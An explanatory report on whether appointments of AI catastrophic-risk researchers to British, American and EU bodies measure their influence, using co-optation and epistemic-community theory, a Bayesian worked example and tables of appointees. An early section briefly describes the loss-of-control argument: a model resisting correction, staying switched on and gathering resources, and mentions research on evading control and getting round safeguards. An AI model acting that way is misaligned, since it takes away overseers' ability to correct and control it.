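# Appointments of AI risk researchers to government posts as a measure of influence

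## The government posts and why they are read as a sign of influence

Since 2023 the British and American governments, the European Commission and several international bodies have given posts to researchers known for warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some ran public bodies, some tested AI models, and some sat on advisory panels. Their supporters and opponents have both treated the appointments as a measure of how much influence the researchers' ideas have gained. Appointments may not measure this, because a government can hire people for reasons that have little to do with taking their advice.

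### Catastrophic risk and the people who studied it

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, the permanent loss of human control or harm of similar scale. One route is misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. The other is loss of control. Those who worry about it argue that developers train a modern model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to score well without acquiring the aim they had in mind. If such a model could also plan over long periods and act through computers, staying switched on and gathering resources would help it with almost any aim, and people trying to correct it would be an obstacle. Critics dispute most of these steps, and many also think the argument draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as fraud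 and biased decisions.

Alan Turing voiced a version of this worry in 1951, but for a long time hardly anyone worked on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a small institute in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. OpenAI and DeepMind later formed small safety teams. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours guessed that about 400 people in the world worked directly on the problem.

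Much of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using reasoning and evidence. Its largest funder of AI work was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement and the research field overlap, but many people who worry about catastrophic risk reject the effective altruist label, and critics often apply it to them anyway. In this report, an AI risk researcher is someone who, before taking a government post, had published or worked mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. This definition excludes some famous computer scientists who began worrying about that risk late.

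Governments turned to AI risk researchers quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of academics in signing a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Ministers had to respond, but very few of their officials had ever worked on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Most people with that experience were at the companies, on company salaries. Many of those willing to leave for a civil service job had spent years thinking about what a dangerous model would look like and how to test for one.

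British ministers still make the case for hiring experts in these terms. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the country's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the factory inspectorate of 1833. Laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. The comparison works well for expertise but poorly for power, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill and their nearest British successors in AI have no equivalent.

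### The bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce set up earlier that year, and took its current name in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release, studies how to make them safer, and briefs ministers and allied governments. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its research covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, ways to get round models' safeguards, and whether a model could evade attempts to control it. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its two directors have written directly to the prime minister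 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and drawing top technical people into government for less pay than industry offers. They also point out that its access depends on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. No change of staff in London caused the interruption, so an appointee may not deserve the credit or blame for what the institute achieves.

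President Biden's administration created the US centre as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Opinions differ on how much that changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* carried a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* treats the loss of the word "safety" as a signal of lighter rules. Lutnick's remarks, reprinted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, support both views. He wanted a place where someone could check whether a model was safe,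 and he added, "we're not going to regulate it."

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" in government use. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A researcher who joined in order to see AI regulated might be uncomfortable with the last of these tasks.

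The centre is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It formally answers to the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. This is consistent with an earlier report, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Like the UK institute, the centre has no legal power over companies. An order of June 2026 asks developers to submit new models 30 days before release, but they may decline. The centre also has no statute of its own, though a bill to give it one passed a House committee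 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 within its digital policy department, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Specialists in Brussels therefore work close to enforcement powers that their colleagues in London and Washington lack, though the Commission decides whether to use them.

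The international panels have no binding power, by design. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. In it, around 100 experts summarise the evidence on risk but do not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly created a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and governments are free to ignore its reports.

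### What kind of post, and what it might mean

An executive post, such as a directorship at the UK institute, carries power over staff, budget or decisions. A technical post involves research or testing, and most of the institute's specialists hold one. An advisory seat is a place on a body that only makes recommendations.

Official descriptions can obscure the differences between these kinds of post. In April 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described five newcomers as members of an "executive leadership team", though one was a senior adviser. People also move between kinds of post. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in September 2026. She became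 the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to a new AI Taskforce. Someone counting appointments could record this as two gains, two losses or no change.

Rank is not a reliable measure of influence either. An adviser whom a prime minister trusts may affect policy more than the head of a small testing office. Some advisory posts also carry legal powers. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission may respond by using its enforcement powers.

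An appointment may reflect lasting influence, temporary access or a supply of expertise. Appointees have lasting influence if they change what a government does in a way that would not have happened otherwise and that outlives the appointment. They have temporary access if decision-makers listen to them only until the post, the patron or the government is gone. They supply expertise if they do technical work that another competent specialist could have done, for aims the government had already chosen. The fact that a government hired someone is compatible with all three.

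### How the appointments became an argument

Before late 2022, few people outside AI risk research cared who its researchers worked for. That November, the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most visible donor, and his foundation had promised more than $100 million in grants in its first months, with AI risk among its main causes. A political committee he financed had also spent over $10 million backing a researcher who had worked on AI policy and who lost a 2022 congressional primary. After the collapse, effective altruism, which had presented itself as unusually careful about doing good, had to explain its closeness to a fraud, and its political spending looked more sinister than before.

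The government posts came in the middle of this. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy money was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in early November, during the Bletchley summit. On the summit's second day, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not mention catastrophic risk, but many in the industry saw the episode as the movement's attempt to seize a company, and they began to ask where else people tied to it held positions.

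Government was an easy place to look for signs of influence because the names of appointees were public. Critics, some of them investors who wanted faster development and others academics who wanted attention for present harms, cited the appointments as proof that a wealthy faction had captured AI policy. People inside the movement, short of good news, cited the same appointments as proof that their ideas had survived the scandal and reached the people in charge. Both camps assumed that a post means power, and each had a motive to believe it. Neither had much reason to dwell on how small the pool of candidates was, which meant that a government that only wanted competent testers would probably have hired several of the same people.

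### Institutional dates, 2023 to December 2026

The bodies have changed names, parent departments and political leadership often enough to confuse any before-and-after comparison. Britain moved science policy between departments five times in about 20 years, according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the July 2026 break-up of the science ministry, DSIT. In October 2026, the US president added a layer above the US centre. He put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new group that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

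| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | UK | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| April 2023 | UK | The government announces the taskforce that becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK, US | Bletchley summit; both governments announce AI safety institutes |
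| January 2024 | EU | The Commission decides to set up the AI Office |
| 5 July 2024 | UK | Labour takes office under Keir Starmer |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 1 December 2024 | EU | A new Commission takes office, again under Ursula von der Leyen |
| 20 January 2025 | US | President Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
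| June 2025 | US | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2025 | UN | The General Assembly creates its scientific panel on AI |
| 25 June 2026 | US | A House committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law |
| 20 July 2026 | UK | Andy Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister |
| 21–22 July 2026 | UK | Burnham breaks up the science department; the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, and an AI Taskforce begins |
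| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models begins |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Trump orders the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" |
| Early October 2026 | US | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| By 12 October 2026 | US | CAISI has become CAISSI, the name Reuters uses on that date |

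## How to tell influence, access and expertise supply apart

Two findings would count against a claim that an appointee had lasting influence. One is that officials had settled on the change before the appointee arrived, or that similar governments without such an appointee made it at about the same time, which suggests the government might have made it anyway. The other is that the change ended when the appointee or the government left office.

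"Temporary access" is the wrong description if nobody with power ever listened to the appointee, since that is no access at all. It also understates the appointee's effect if officials kept following the advice long after the appointee left. "Expertise supply" is wrong if the appointee changed what the government was trying to achieve, or if nobody else available could have done the work. It also looks doubtful if the government turned down better testers to hire someone with a particular view of the danger.

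An appointee can both supply expertise and have influence. An engineer could spend four days a week building tests that any good engineer could build, and on the fifth persuade a minister to require them by law. It still helps to consider influence, access and expertise supply separately at first, because they lead to different expectations about things an outsider can check.

| What to check | Lasting influence | Temporary access | Expertise supply |
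|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the post | Someone whose published views differ from the department's | Someone whom a particular minister or aide knows and trusts | The best available specialist, whatever that person thinks about catastrophic risk |
| What powers the post carries | Control of staff, budget or decisions, or a fixed place in the decision process | Closeness to one decision-maker and little formal power | Control of technical work but not of its aims |
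| Whether advice prevails against the department's earlier preference | Sometimes, including on aims | Sometimes, while the patron is in office | Rarely, and then on technical method |
| Whether a like-minded successor follows | Usually | Rarely, since a new minister brings new advisers | Only if most qualified people happen to think alike |
| What survives a change of government | Rules, duties or aims that the appointee introduced | Little beyond personal contacts | Tests, tools and staff, now working for the new government's aims |

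The first row is the weakest test, given how few qualified candidates there were, and the same shortage weakens the evidence from successors.

Evidence that an appointee's advice prevailed is stronger but harder to get. It requires a dated record of what the department wanted before the appointee arrived, such as a consultation paper or a budget bid, and governments rarely publish the options they rejected. Ministers also sometimes hire outsiders to overrule their own officials. If the minister already held the appointee's view, the minister overruled the department, and the appointee may have contributed little more than the drafting.

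Survival can be misleading evidence of influence because organisations are slow to change. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, drew on research showing that organisations seldom reconsider old choices unless a crisis forces them to. A testing unit might outlast three ministers because none of them reviewed it. Its survival is stronger evidence if a new government reviewed it closely, had a reason to close it and kept it anyway.

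### The selection problem

A minister who already worries about AI will look for appointees who share the worry, and will probably also pay for testing and consider legislation, whether or not the appointees give useful advice. Appointments and cautious policies will then occur together even if the appointees achieve nothing.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 20 of 40 government departments worry about AI and 20 do not. Sixteen of the worried departments hire an AI risk researcher, and so do four of the others. Suppose also that hiring has no effect on policy, and that three quarters of the worried departments adopt a testing rule, with or without a researcher, as do a quarter of the unworried ones. Of the 20 departments with a researcher, 13 adopt the rule (12 worried and 1 unworried). Of the 20 without one, 7 do (3 worried and 4 unworried). Someone who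 did not know which departments were worried would conclude that a researcher nearly doubles the chance of a rule. Among the worried departments alone, the adoption rate is the same with a researcher (12 of 16) as without one (3 of 4).

That last comparison is hard to make with real governments because nobody has a good measure of how worried a minister was beforehand. Speeches are a poor guide, since the appointees may have helped write them.

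Political scientists argued about a version of this problem long before anyone appointed AI researchers. Haas described two views of how leaders respond to a shock. Scholars who draw on organisation theory expect leaders to look for information and defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice. Those who draw on the study of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that helps them pursue goals they already had and widen their coalitions. On the second view, experts work out the details of a policy, help build support for it, and share the blame if it goes wrong. Leaders can also use expert findings to justify waiting, so a minister may appoint someone to study a question in order to delay acting on it.

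Haas thought that experts whom leaders appoint for political reasons may still push policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. The essay cites C. Everett Koop, an American surgeon general, as an expert who resisted pressure. Koop personally opposed abortion but refused to say publicly that there were medical grounds for opposing it, so predicting his official advice from his personal views would have given the wrong answer.

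Researchers also choose which governments to work for. Someone who expects a minister to ignore the evidence will probably stay at a university or a company, so those who accept posts will tend to be people with reason to think they will be listened to. This makes appointees as a group look more persuasive than a randomly placed researcher would be.

The worry that led to the appointment may itself have come from the researchers' earlier work. Haas noted that experts' findings can reach the news and create the shock that sends politicians looking for advice. If a minister read a book about catastrophic risk, became alarmed and hired its author, the book had influence, even if the author changed nothing further in office. Such an appointment is good evidence that the ideas had spread, but poor evidence that putting their author in government achieved anything.

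Haas recommended a laborious comparison of countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and of policy before, during and after their involvement. The researcher then looks for credible alternatives that the experts' advice ruled out, and for other explanations of what the government did. Abrupt changes help most, such as an appointee leaving because of illness while the minister stays, because the government's level of worry is then roughly constant. Economists who study lobbying have used sudden departures similarly. Comparison is harder for AI because there are only a handful of governments to compare, they talk to each other constantly, and they were all exposed to ChatGPT's release in the same month.

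### Selznick: appointment as a way to manage a threat

The best-known sceptical theory of why organisations let outsiders in comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) was about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor river basin in the American South. The region already had powerful farming institutions. The agency announced that it would work through local people, which it called its grass-roots policy.

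Selznick saw the arrangement as less democratic and called it co-optation. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes his definition of it as the absorption of new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". In what Selznick called formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate or accessible to the public sets up committees and associations whose members share the work and the responsibility but get little say in policy. In informal co-optation, the organisation makes real concessions, often without announcing them, to people who already have power and could cause trouble.

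The Authority did both. It organised local farmers' associations that helped to run its programmes but did not control them. It also handed much of its farm work to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the region's better-off farmers. The outsiders it had absorbed then changed the Authority, as the colleges' allies inside it helped to reverse its early policy of keeping wide strips of land around the new reservoirs in public ownership.

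So for Selznick, an appointment means that the organisation needed something from the appointee, either legitimacy or an end to their opposition. Formal co-optation would give an AI risk researcher temporary access at best, and at worst a title without access, which none of the three readings covers. Informal co-optation could produce lasting influence, but only if the appointee had some power that the government had to respect, and it is not obvious what that power would be. In 2023 AI risk researchers had no voters behind them and no control over land or industry. Some had wealthy funders, and several had scientific reputations that a government might want to benefit from or would not want used against it. Formal co-optation therefore seems more plausible, at least for advisory seats.

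Political scientists who have extended the theory treat co-optation as a trade. Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, studied how established powers accommodate rising ones in international institutions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the leading Western economies raised the G20 from a meeting of finance ministers to a meeting of heads of government, which gave Brazil, India and China a place among the leading powers. In return, the three countries pledged money to contain the crisis and backed the G20 as a forum. The Western economies and Japan also kept their own smaller group, the G7. Kruck and Zangl argue that rising powers typically gain privileges this way, but rarely the same ones as the established powers. They also argue that co-optation requires a fundamental challenge to the existing order, because otherwise established powers have no reason to concede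 anything.

That condition makes the theory testable for AI. If appointments were co-optation, they should cluster when a government's handling of AI was under attack, and they should go to people whose criticism did damage. An appointment that nobody was demanding, of a specialist few voters had heard of, fits the theory poorly. But Kruck and Zangl count challenges to leaders' ability to govern as well as challenges to their authority, and leaders whose ability to govern is challenged may bring people in for their expertise. A health ministry that hires epidemiologists during an epidemic would then count as co-opting them, which leaves little to distinguish co-optation from expertise supply. Selznick's narrower definition is a better test because it requires a threat that the appointment was meant to remove.

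Scholars disagree on whether the people brought in gain anything. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, by Holdo and Bengtsson, defines co-optation as absorbing challengers without giving them new advantages. The challengers then stop looking independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. On this account, the appointment reduces the researchers' influence. Loterre's thesaurus entry *cooptation*, taken from the *Encyclopedia of Governance*, allows for either outcome, since absorbing opponents may be merely symbolic or may divert the organisation's resources from their original purpose.

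This flexibility is the most serious weakness of the theory. If the appointee gains power, the co-optation was informal, and if the appointee gains none, it was formal. The theory therefore fits any outcome unless someone says beforehand which variety they expect. Betz reports that many readers also accused Selznick of reification, or treating an organisation as a real being with its own character and needs. Betz thought this mattered only where it got in the way of asking clear questions. It can do so with governments, since "the government co-opted its critics" leaves out which minister or official wanted the appointment and who opposed it. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the Authority, replaces Selznick's account with one based on conflict, in which New Deal battles, policy networks and outright domination shaped the agency. Applied to AI, that approach would treat an appointment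 as a move in a fight between parts of a government, and the appointee's influence would depend on who won.

Holdo instead questions the motive for co-optation, arguing that it may often be the wrong strategy even for those who care only about keeping power. When they need legitimacy, they may do better to cooperate conditionally with a movement and leave it intact, because an endorsement from people who have visibly surrendered is worth little. A government that wants the public to believe its safety tests has some reason to leave its testers free to report bad news.

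### Haas: appointment as a way for ideas to get in

While Selznick was interested in what an organisation does to the outsiders it absorbs, Haas was interested in their effect on the organisation. He studied epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members of an epistemic community share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

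AI risk researchers fit this definition loosely. They agree that preventing a catastrophe matters a great deal, and they give broadly similar accounts of how a model could become dangerous. But they disagree about standards of evidence, including how much weight to give a theoretical argument or a laboratory test contrived to make a model misbehave, and they have no accepted way to show that a future model will be safe. Their policy projects also differ, since some want a halt to frontier development while others work at the companies doing it.

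Disagreement of this kind may not disqualify them. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions, united by common ground against their rivals. They still played a key part in creating the shared understanding on which the superpowers came to base their negotiations. But Adler also described a political selection of ideas, in which governments adopted some new concepts and not others. The selection problem therefore remains, because the ideas that succeeded may have been the ones that suited the governments choosing them.

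Haas's causal account starts with uncertainty. Officials facing a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, turn to specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, and this can change what the officials think is in their country's interest. An official who had regarded AI purely as an industry to promote might, for example, come to see an untested model as a security problem. The specialists' community makes such a change last by gaining bureaucratic power. Its members take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes part of how the organisation works.

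On this theory, an appointment is a necessary step towards lasting influence, since Haas thought that ideas would be "sterile without carriers", but it does not guarantee that influence. In the same essay, Haas cites figures showing that the number of scientific and technical staff in the US federal government rose from about 124,000 in 1954 to about 238,000 in 1983. Yet the studies of science policy that Haas reviewed found that scientists had, at best, slight and transitory influence. Politicians expected to stay in control when they delegated a question. When the evidence was ambiguous and the experts split into factions, officials tended to settle the matter on political grounds. The evidence on AI risk is ambiguous and the experts are split, so Haas's review gives a reason to start with a fairly low estimate of appointees' influence.

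Haas also proposed a way to tell an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is a generous view of experts, who have careers and reputations to protect, but it gives critics of the AI appointments something to look for. If tests repeatedly failed to find a danger that an appointee had predicted, and the appointee kept recommending the same measures for new reasons, that would support the critics' case.

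The theory has drawn many objections, several of them from Haas himself. Studies of pesticide regulation in the United States, Britain and Canada found that governments given the same expert consensus often responded differently, so the consensus alone cannot explain what they did. Critics have also asked whether experts pass on deeper economic interests in technical language. Haas thought this went too far, and pointed to corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings about the ozone layer against their company's immediate interests. Some also worry, on democratic grounds, that giving decisions to a small group of specialists moves those decisions further from the public. This objection concerns whether expert influence is good, and people who raise it usually assume that the influence is real.

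Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often one case at a time. Scholars are more likely to write up a community that changed a treaty than one that nobody listened to, so single-case studies are weak evidence of how often experts in government succeed.

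Influence can also be hard to see. Haas mentions negotiations over international commodity agreements that collapsed after governments concluded from new knowledge that cooperation would bring no joint gains. The experts' findings affected the outcome even though no agreement resulted. Similarly, an AI risk researcher who persuaded a ministry to drop a useless safety rule would have changed policy, but a count of new safety rules would not include that change.

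### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising probabilities, can combine these different kinds of evidence. It starts with a probability for each reading before any evidence. For each new observation, one multiplies each reading's probability by how likely the observation would be if that reading were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The numbers here are invented and describe no real appointee.

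Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.2 for lasting influence, 0.4 for temporary access and 0.4 for expertise supply. The first observation is the appointment itself. A government about to be influenced would very probably make one, but so would a government that wanted a trusted voice or a competent tester, so the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.32 and 0.32. Dividing these by their sum, 0.82, gives about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39, so the appointment raises the probability of lasting influence by about two percentage points.

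Next, the government changes and the new one appoints a like-minded successor. This would be fairly likely if the first appointee had changed how the department saw the problem (0.6) and unlikely if the first appointment had depended on a friendly minister (0.1). It would be somewhat likely if the government only wanted expertise, because many of the experts think alike (0.3). Finally, a dated record shows that the appointee won a decision against the department's earlier view. Someone with influence might well do this (0.5), someone with a powerful patron occasionally would (0.15), and someone hired to run tests hardly ever would (0.05).

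| Observation | How likely it is under influence, access, supply | Probabilities afterwards for influence, access, supply |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| The appointment | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.22, 0.39, 0.39 |
| A like-minded successor under a new government | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.46, 0.14, 0.41 |
| A decision won against the department's prior view | 0.5, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 |

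(Because of rounding, some rows add up to slightly more than one.)

Nearly all of the change in the probabilities comes from the last two observations, the like-minded successor and the decision won. The successor is mainly evidence against access. It multiplies the odds of influence relative to access by six, but relative to supply by only two. The decision is mainly evidence against supply, multiplying the odds of influence by about ten relative to supply and about three relative to access. With no like-minded successor and no decision won, the probability of influence would have fallen to about 0.07, even though the appointment was the same.

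The calculation assumes that the observations are independent once one knows which reading is true, and they may well not be. A frightening incident could lead a new government both to keep a like-minded adviser and to overrule its cautious officials, whoever the adviser was. Suppose that, once a like-minded successor is in place, the chance that the government overrules its officials is 0.3 under access and 0.25 under supply, while it stays at 0.5 under influence. The final probability of influence then drops from 0.85 to about 0.62. This is the selection problem again, because the government's worry produces both pieces of evidence.

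The figures 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05 apply to a single decision chosen before its outcome was known. A supporter who searches through ten decisions and reports the one win has much weaker evidence. If the ten are independent, an appointee who only supplies expertise has a 40% chance of at least one win by luck, and one with temporary access has an 80% chance. Using these chances in the last step gives a probability of influence of about 0.63.

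The other large assumption is that exactly one reading is true. An engineer could spend most of the week building tests that others could have built, and still change the law. To allow for such people, we can split the starting 0.2 for influence into 0.1 for influence alone and 0.1 for influence together with expertise supply, and assume that both kinds of appointee produce the same evidence. After all three observations, the probability of lasting influence is still 0.85. But half of that is now the probability that the appointee also supplied expertise, so the total probability of expertise supply is 0.50, compared with 0.08 in the simpler calculation. The probabilities of influence and expertise supply add up to more than one because both can be true of the same person. Ordinary technical work is therefore only weak evidence that an appointee lacked influence, and winning a decision on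 one subject doesn't show what the appointee did with the rest of the job.

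## Lists and counts of appointees

Neither the British nor the American government publishes a list of the AI risk researchers it employs. Anyone counting them has to collect names from press notices, staff biographies and recruitment returns, and then decide whom to include, a choice that can more than double the total.

### Twenty leaders and advisers

The table below covers twenty people who led or advised the UK institute or the US centre, or held a national advisory post on AI. Information on most of the posts comes from official pages, including the British government's biographies *Ollie Ilott*, *Adam Beaumont* and *Nate Burnikell*, and a list of the science department's appointments in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The source for Ilott's latest job is Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and the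 sources for the American directors of 2026 are press reports. Where these sources omit someone's earlier career, the table uses public biographies. A dash means the source gives no date or job.

| Person | Earlier work | Post and kind | Start | End | Next job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair, UK institute (advisory) | February 2025 (listed term) | Listed as ended | — | Parallel Parliament |
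| Ollie Ilott | Civil servant, prime minister's office | Founding director, UK institute (executive) | 2023 | By August 2025 | Interim head of AI in the science department, then AI Taskforce | *Ollie Ilott* |
| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer, GCHQ (signals intelligence) | Interim director, UK institute (executive) | — | By November 2026 | — | *Adam Beaumont* |
| Henry de Zoete | Entrepreneur; AI adviser to Rishi Sunak | Director, UK institute (executive) | — | In post November 2026 | — | de Zoete and Burnikell |
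| Nate Burnikell | Civil servant, COVID-19 and Ukraine programmes | Several posts, then director, UK institute (executive) | 2023 | In post November 2026 | — | *Nate Burnikell* |
| Jade Leung | Head of governance team, OpenAI | Chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser (executive, advisory) | — | September 2026 | Vice-chair and taskforce adviser; part-time at the Hoover Institution | Cabinet Office |
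| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK institute (technical) | — | — | — | AI Security Institute |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford, Google DeepMind | Research director, UK institute (technical) | — | — | — | AI Security Institute |
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning professor, Montreal | Advisory board, UK institute (advisory) | — | — | — | AI Security Institute |
| Matt Clifford | Start-up investor | Lead reviewer, national AI action plan (advisory) | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 | — | Parallel Parliament |
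| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director, US centre (executive) | February 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Elham Tabassi | NIST scientist | Chief technology officer, US centre (executive) | February 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI; founder, Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety, US centre (technical) | April 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Adam Russell | University AI research director | Chief vision officer, US centre (executive) | April 2024 | — | — | NIST |
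| Mara Campbell | Commerce Department official | Acting chief operating officer, US centre (executive) | April 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Rob Reich | Political theorist, Stanford | Senior adviser, US centre (advisory) | April 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Mark Latonero | White House AI policy; human rights research | Head of international engagement, US centre (executive) | April 2024 | — | — | NIST |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, Anthropic | Director, US centre (executive) | April 2026 | Four days later | — | The Next Web |
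| Chris Fall | Energy Department science official | Director, US centre (executive) | April 2026 | July 2026 | — | The Next Web |
| Arvind Raman | Engineering dean; director of NIST | Acting director, US centre (executive) | July 2026 | In post November 2026 | — | The Next Web |

The sources record the end of a post or term for seven of the twenty appointees. They give a next job for only two of the seven, Ilott and Leung, who both stayed with the British government in some role. Kelly went on to work at Anthropic, but NIST's page covers only the team's arrival. Someone who relied on official pages would therefore miss the moves critics care about most, which are those into companies.

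The dates can also mislead. Parallel Parliament gives February 2025 as the start of Hogarth's term, though he had chaired the institute's predecessor since June 2023. A simple count gives Hogarth and Clifford the same weight as a full-time director, although Hogarth's post took ten days a year and Clifford's took four to eight days a month for six weeks.

Some appointees have not been publicly named. According to Reuters, the White House planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to report to its science policy director and its national cyber director, but nobody had disclosed their names. The EU's AI Office is missing from the table for a similar reason. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official, but the office hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whose CVs the Commission does not routinely publish.

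### Who counts as an AI risk researcher

A strict rule would count appointees who had already published research on catastrophic risk from AI or technical ways to prevent it. A middle rule would count those who had worked full-time in a job or team devoted to AI safety, risk or governance, inside or outside government. A loose rule would count anyone who had worked for, invested in or taken money from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since critics often treat these organisations as one network.

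| Rule | Who meets it | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Bengio, Burns, Christiano, Irving, Leung | 5 |
| Middle | Beaumont, Burns, Christiano, de Zoete, Irving, Latonero, Leung, Tabassi | 8 |
| Loose | Bengio, Burns, Christiano, Hogarth, Irving, Leung, Summerfield | 7 |
| All three | Burns, Christiano, Irving, Leung | 4 |
| At least one | All those named above | 11 |

The loose rule gives a smaller total than the middle one because the two rules count different people. Tabassi led the work on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and Latonero worked on technology and human rights. Both meet the middle rule, but neither was known for warning of catastrophe. Summerfield, a neuroscientist, meets the loose rule only because he had worked at Google DeepMind.

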